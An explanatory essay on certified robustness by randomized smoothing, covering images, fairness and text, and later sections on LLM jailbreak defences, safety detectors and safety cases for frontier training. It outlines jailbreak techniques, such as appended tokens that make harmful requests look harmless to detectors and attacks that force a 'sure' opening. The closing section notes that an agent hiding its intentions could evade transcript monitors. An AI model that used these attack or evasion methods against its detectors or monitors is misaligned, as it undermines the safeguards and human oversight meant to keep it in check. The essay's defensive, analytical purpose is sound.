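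The simplest example is a random classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. Smoothing certifies every input at a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.67σ. If there are ten equally common classes, the smoothed classifier is wrong for nine inputs out of ten. This would show up in certified accuracy on a test set, which counts only correct answers. But certified accuracy is an average over images with known labels, so a user cannot use it to check whether a particular new answer is right.

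Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the region where the class doesn't change. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Withholding certificates would do little against an attacker who has a copy of the base network, since that attacker can run CERTIFY too.

### What a known attack bound adds

Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction cannot change if the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes how a defender can use this. Suppose no attacker can change an input by more than r. The defender certifies each input as it arrives, and abstains unless the certified radius is larger than r. If an attacker changed the input, the original lies within r of the input that arrived, and therefore within the certified radius, so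 the smoothed classifier gives both the same answer. The defender never needs to see the original or to know whether there was an attack.

Dan's false claim succeeds because it moves his application by 5, far beyond the radius of 0.73. A lender who checks payslips to the nearest 0.5 could rule out a change that large, and the certificate would then be useful.

Testing cannot exclude a class of attacks, because a failed attack may only show that the tester's method was weak. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the language model Llama-3-8B behind a filter. An attack designed against the model alone succeeded on 8% of 50 harmful prompts, averaged over three attempts. An attack designed against the model and filter together succeeded on 88%, and on 99.3% with five times as many search steps. Someone who ran only the first attack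 would have concluded that the defence worked 92% of the time.

Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that people who hear the word "guaranteed" may neglect other defences, which would turn certification into "security theatre". They support this prediction about human behaviour mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees. Their argument is a good reason to state a certificate's limits next to its radius, but a weak reason to avoid certificates.

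### Does the distance match real attacks?

Cullen and colleagues give a formula for converting a certified radius r from one measure of distance to another. In d dimensions, an ℓp radius of r covers ℓq changes up to

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

The factor from ℓ2 to ℓ1 is 1, so the radius stays the same. The factor from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ is 1/√d, so the radius shrinks severely for large images.

Some changes fit none of these distances. Suppose an image of 28 × 28 pixels shows a white vertical bar, 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the bar one pixel sideways turns 20 black pixels white and 20 white pixels black, so the ℓ2 length of the change is √40, or about 6.3. With 100,000 runs, certifying that radius would require noise with σ of at least 1.7, well above the full range of a pixel value, which is 0 to 1. Yet a person would barely notice the shift, and an attacker could cause it by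 nudging the camera.

A radius also means little without knowledge of the data. As Cullen and colleagues point out, a radius of 2 around a sample might contain every other sample in one dataset and none in another. The safety case therefore has to be based on what an attacker can physically do. An ℓ2 bound may be easy to defend if the only threat is electrical interference of a measured strength, but if an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign, the bound has to cover the change the sticker makes to the image.

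### Is the fairness metric the right one?

The meaning of a fairness certificate depends on the metric d. The loan model smoothed with σ = 1 is fair to Ann and Ben only because the distance between them under d is 0.40. A regulator who thinks group membership should not matter would set that distance to 0 and call the same model unfair. Running the model more times cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which differences between people may justify different treatment.

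The choice of comparison also matters when a lender or auditor interprets a failure. Many bias tests for language models compare the answers to two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, such as a name. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that these tests rely on the unstated assumption that the detail caused any difference in the answers. But language models also answer differently when a prompt is merely paraphrased, so the paper uses paraphrases as a baseline. If changing the name alters 8% of answers and paraphrasing alters 7%, most of the 8% may have nothing to do with demographics.

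### Is the certified model the one in use?

Operators have a reason to serve the base network f instead of the smoothed classifier g, because one run takes much less compute than 100. If they do, the certificate doesn't apply to the model in use, since it covers only g. Even a system that votes over noisy copies of the input can differ from the exact g near a decision boundary. Updating f also invalidates the certificate unless someone transfers it to the new network or repeats the certification.

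This gap is easier to close than the others because the operator controls the relevant facts. In the safety case, the operator can record the version of f, the noise level, the number of runs per answer, the rule for abstaining and the steps that prepare an input before noise is added. An auditor can then compare that record with the running system.

### Failure probabilities and failure rates

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aircraft, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if it is "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The usual α of 0.001 looks a million times too large by comparison. Tripling the number of runs cuts α to one in a billion, so a vendor could appear to meet the aviation figure with a modest amount of extra computation.

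The failure probability α applies to one certificate and has no unit of time, so it is a different quantity from a failure rate per hour, which measures how often dangerous events occur in use, whatever causes them.

Suppose a camera system classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and certifies each at an α of one in a billion. On average, at most 0.000036 certificates an hour are false. If the classifier mislabels 1% of images, it makes 360 mistakes an hour, whatever the value of α. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that exceed the certified radius.

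Reducing false certificates to one in a billion per hour would require an α of about 3 in 100 trillion. For a unanimous vote and a fixed radius, that takes only about 4.5 times as many runs as α = 0.001, so sampling error is, in theory, the easiest part of the failure rate to reduce. In practice, even with α = 0.001, certifying one hour of pictures would take 46 days at the 110 seconds per ImageNet image that Cohen and colleagues reported.

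A failure rate is also hard to define when an attacker causes the failures. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from past records, but an attacker may do nothing for a year and then attack repeatedly. Aviation has a related difficulty with software because design errors do not occur at random. Under aviation guidance, developers follow stricter processes where a failure would have worse consequences, rather than assigning a probability to design errors.

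Article 15 of the EU AI Act calls for high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should, where appropriate, take measures against, but it doesn't specify a radius, α or failure rate either. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to select and apply formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust, but it doesn't supply a general pass mark. A developer who relies on a certificate therefore has to justify the radius and α for the intended use.

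Cullen and colleagues add that the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's risk framework both call for continuous monitoring. A certificate issued before deployment can be only a small part of that monitoring.

### Smoothing over text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so Gaussian noise does not apply directly to its input. Smoothing instead hides, replaces or deletes tokens at random. The distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions where their tokens differ.

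Chen and colleagues derive guarantees for this setting with the same budgeting argument that leads to a half-space for images. Suppose the noise hides each token independently with probability β, and an attacker has replaced d tokens. With probability β^d, the noise hides all d of them, and the noisy text looks the same as it would have without the attack. Otherwise at least one replaced token is visible, and a worst-case base network could use it to change its answer. If the right answer has probability p_A on the original text, its probability on the altered text is therefore at least

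p_A − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, the right answer keeps its majority after six replacements, because the bound is 0.99 − 0.47 = 0.52. With β = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.49 after a single replacement, so there is no guarantee. Protecting against six replacements therefore means hiding nine tokens out of ten, and the base network must still identify the text's topic from the remaining tenth.

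The number of runs is modest compared with image smoothing. At α = 0.001 and β = 0.9, 19 unanimous votes are enough to certify two replacements, and 217 are enough for six. But each vote is a call to a large model, and a service would have to pay for every call on every message. This is one reason *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes its cheaper marginal certificate for language models as well as image classifiers.

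Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to safety detectors, which decide whether a prompt is harmful. Their noise replaces tokens with random ones. For the same p_A, this certifies at least as many replacements as hiding tokens does. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. When the attacker could change only a padded region of the prompt, a detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41.

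These radii are small compared with the 20-token endings that Chen and colleagues added to prompts in their attacks. An attacker can use 20 tokens to ask for a refusal and an explanation of the danger, which makes a harmful request look harmless to the detector. The smoothed defences still appeared more than 60% robust to this attack, but Chen and colleagues consider that figure far too high because random noise disrupts the attack's search without removing the weakness. Neither the certificates nor the attacks show how robust these detectors are to changes of about 6 to 20 tokens.

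Certifying what a language model writes is harder than certifying a detector. One option is to prove that the model's first word will not be "sure", since many attacks try to force that opening. Chen and colleagues set the required probability at 1 − 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, establishing that probability by counting votes would take about 690,000 unanimous runs at α = 0.001, before allowing for any attack. This certificate would also offer no protection against an attack that aims for a different opening. Another option is to have a judge label each complete answer as safe or unsafe and smooth over those labels. Chen and colleagues consider this the most general approach but expect practical certificates to remain difficult to obtain.

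### Guarantees that depend on more than the noise

SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) by making several copies of a prompt, changing random characters in each and taking a majority vote over the results. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) report in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption rarely holds. Their certificate allows a small probability that the attack still succeeds, which they estimate from the measured success of known attacks.

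This is more realistic, but it gives up protection against unknown attacks. With 11 copies, an attack that survives on each copy with probability 0.1 wins the vote about 0.03% of the time, but a new attack that survives with probability 0.6 wins about 75% of the time. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the survival probability, which comes from testing.

*CluCERT* (2025) filters out the less informative tokens, then smooths by substituting synonyms. It calculates the certified radius on the filtered text. If an attacker edits the original text, the filter might keep different tokens, so one edit could become several in the filtered text. A safety case would therefore need evidence that the filter is stable under such edits.

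Attacks can also change the length of a text. If an attacker inserts tokens, the defender can recover the original only by deleting them, so a certificate for the received text has to cover deletions. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion as its noise, at an adaptable rate.

### Sampling prompts to measure bias

*Lumos* (2025) offers a different kind of certificate for language models: a confidence interval for how often the model behaves as required. The user describes a population of prompts, and the system runs the model on a random sample of them to calculate the interval. The properties it covers include counterfactual bias, where changing a demographic detail changes the answer. Its examples use between 50 and 1,000 samples, at 95% confidence.

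If 200 pairs of prompts show no bias, the Clopper–Pearson bound puts the rate of biased pairs below 1.5% with 95% confidence, and 1,000 such pairs put it below 0.3%. This test takes far fewer runs than smoothing a thousand prompts, and its guarantee applies to the original model. But the guarantee is an average over the chosen population, so the model could still be biased on every prompt about one rare job. An unfairly treated applicant could not use the certificate to challenge the decision. The user also has to rule out differences that any rewording would cause. Language models sample their answers at random, so two runs on the same prompt can disagree. *Compared to What?* cites recent methods that remove this source of disagreement by using the same random draws for both prompts.

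### Safety cases for frontier training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

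According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. They recommend attacking the isolated test environments to find gaps, storing records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects a serious problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, describes alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring from training to deployment.

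A smoothing certificate could most directly support a safety claim about the monitor. If the monitor is a classifier that reads an agent's transcript and flags dangerous behaviour, smoothing could show that replacing a few tokens would not remove the flag. The published radii of 2 to 6 tokens are very small compared with a transcript of thousands of tokens. The larger obstacle is that the agent writes the transcript itself. When an attacker tampers with a photograph, the defender may be able to limit how far the altered version is from the original. An agent that hides its intentions has no original transcript to stay close to, so there is no known bound on the attack for a certificate to use.
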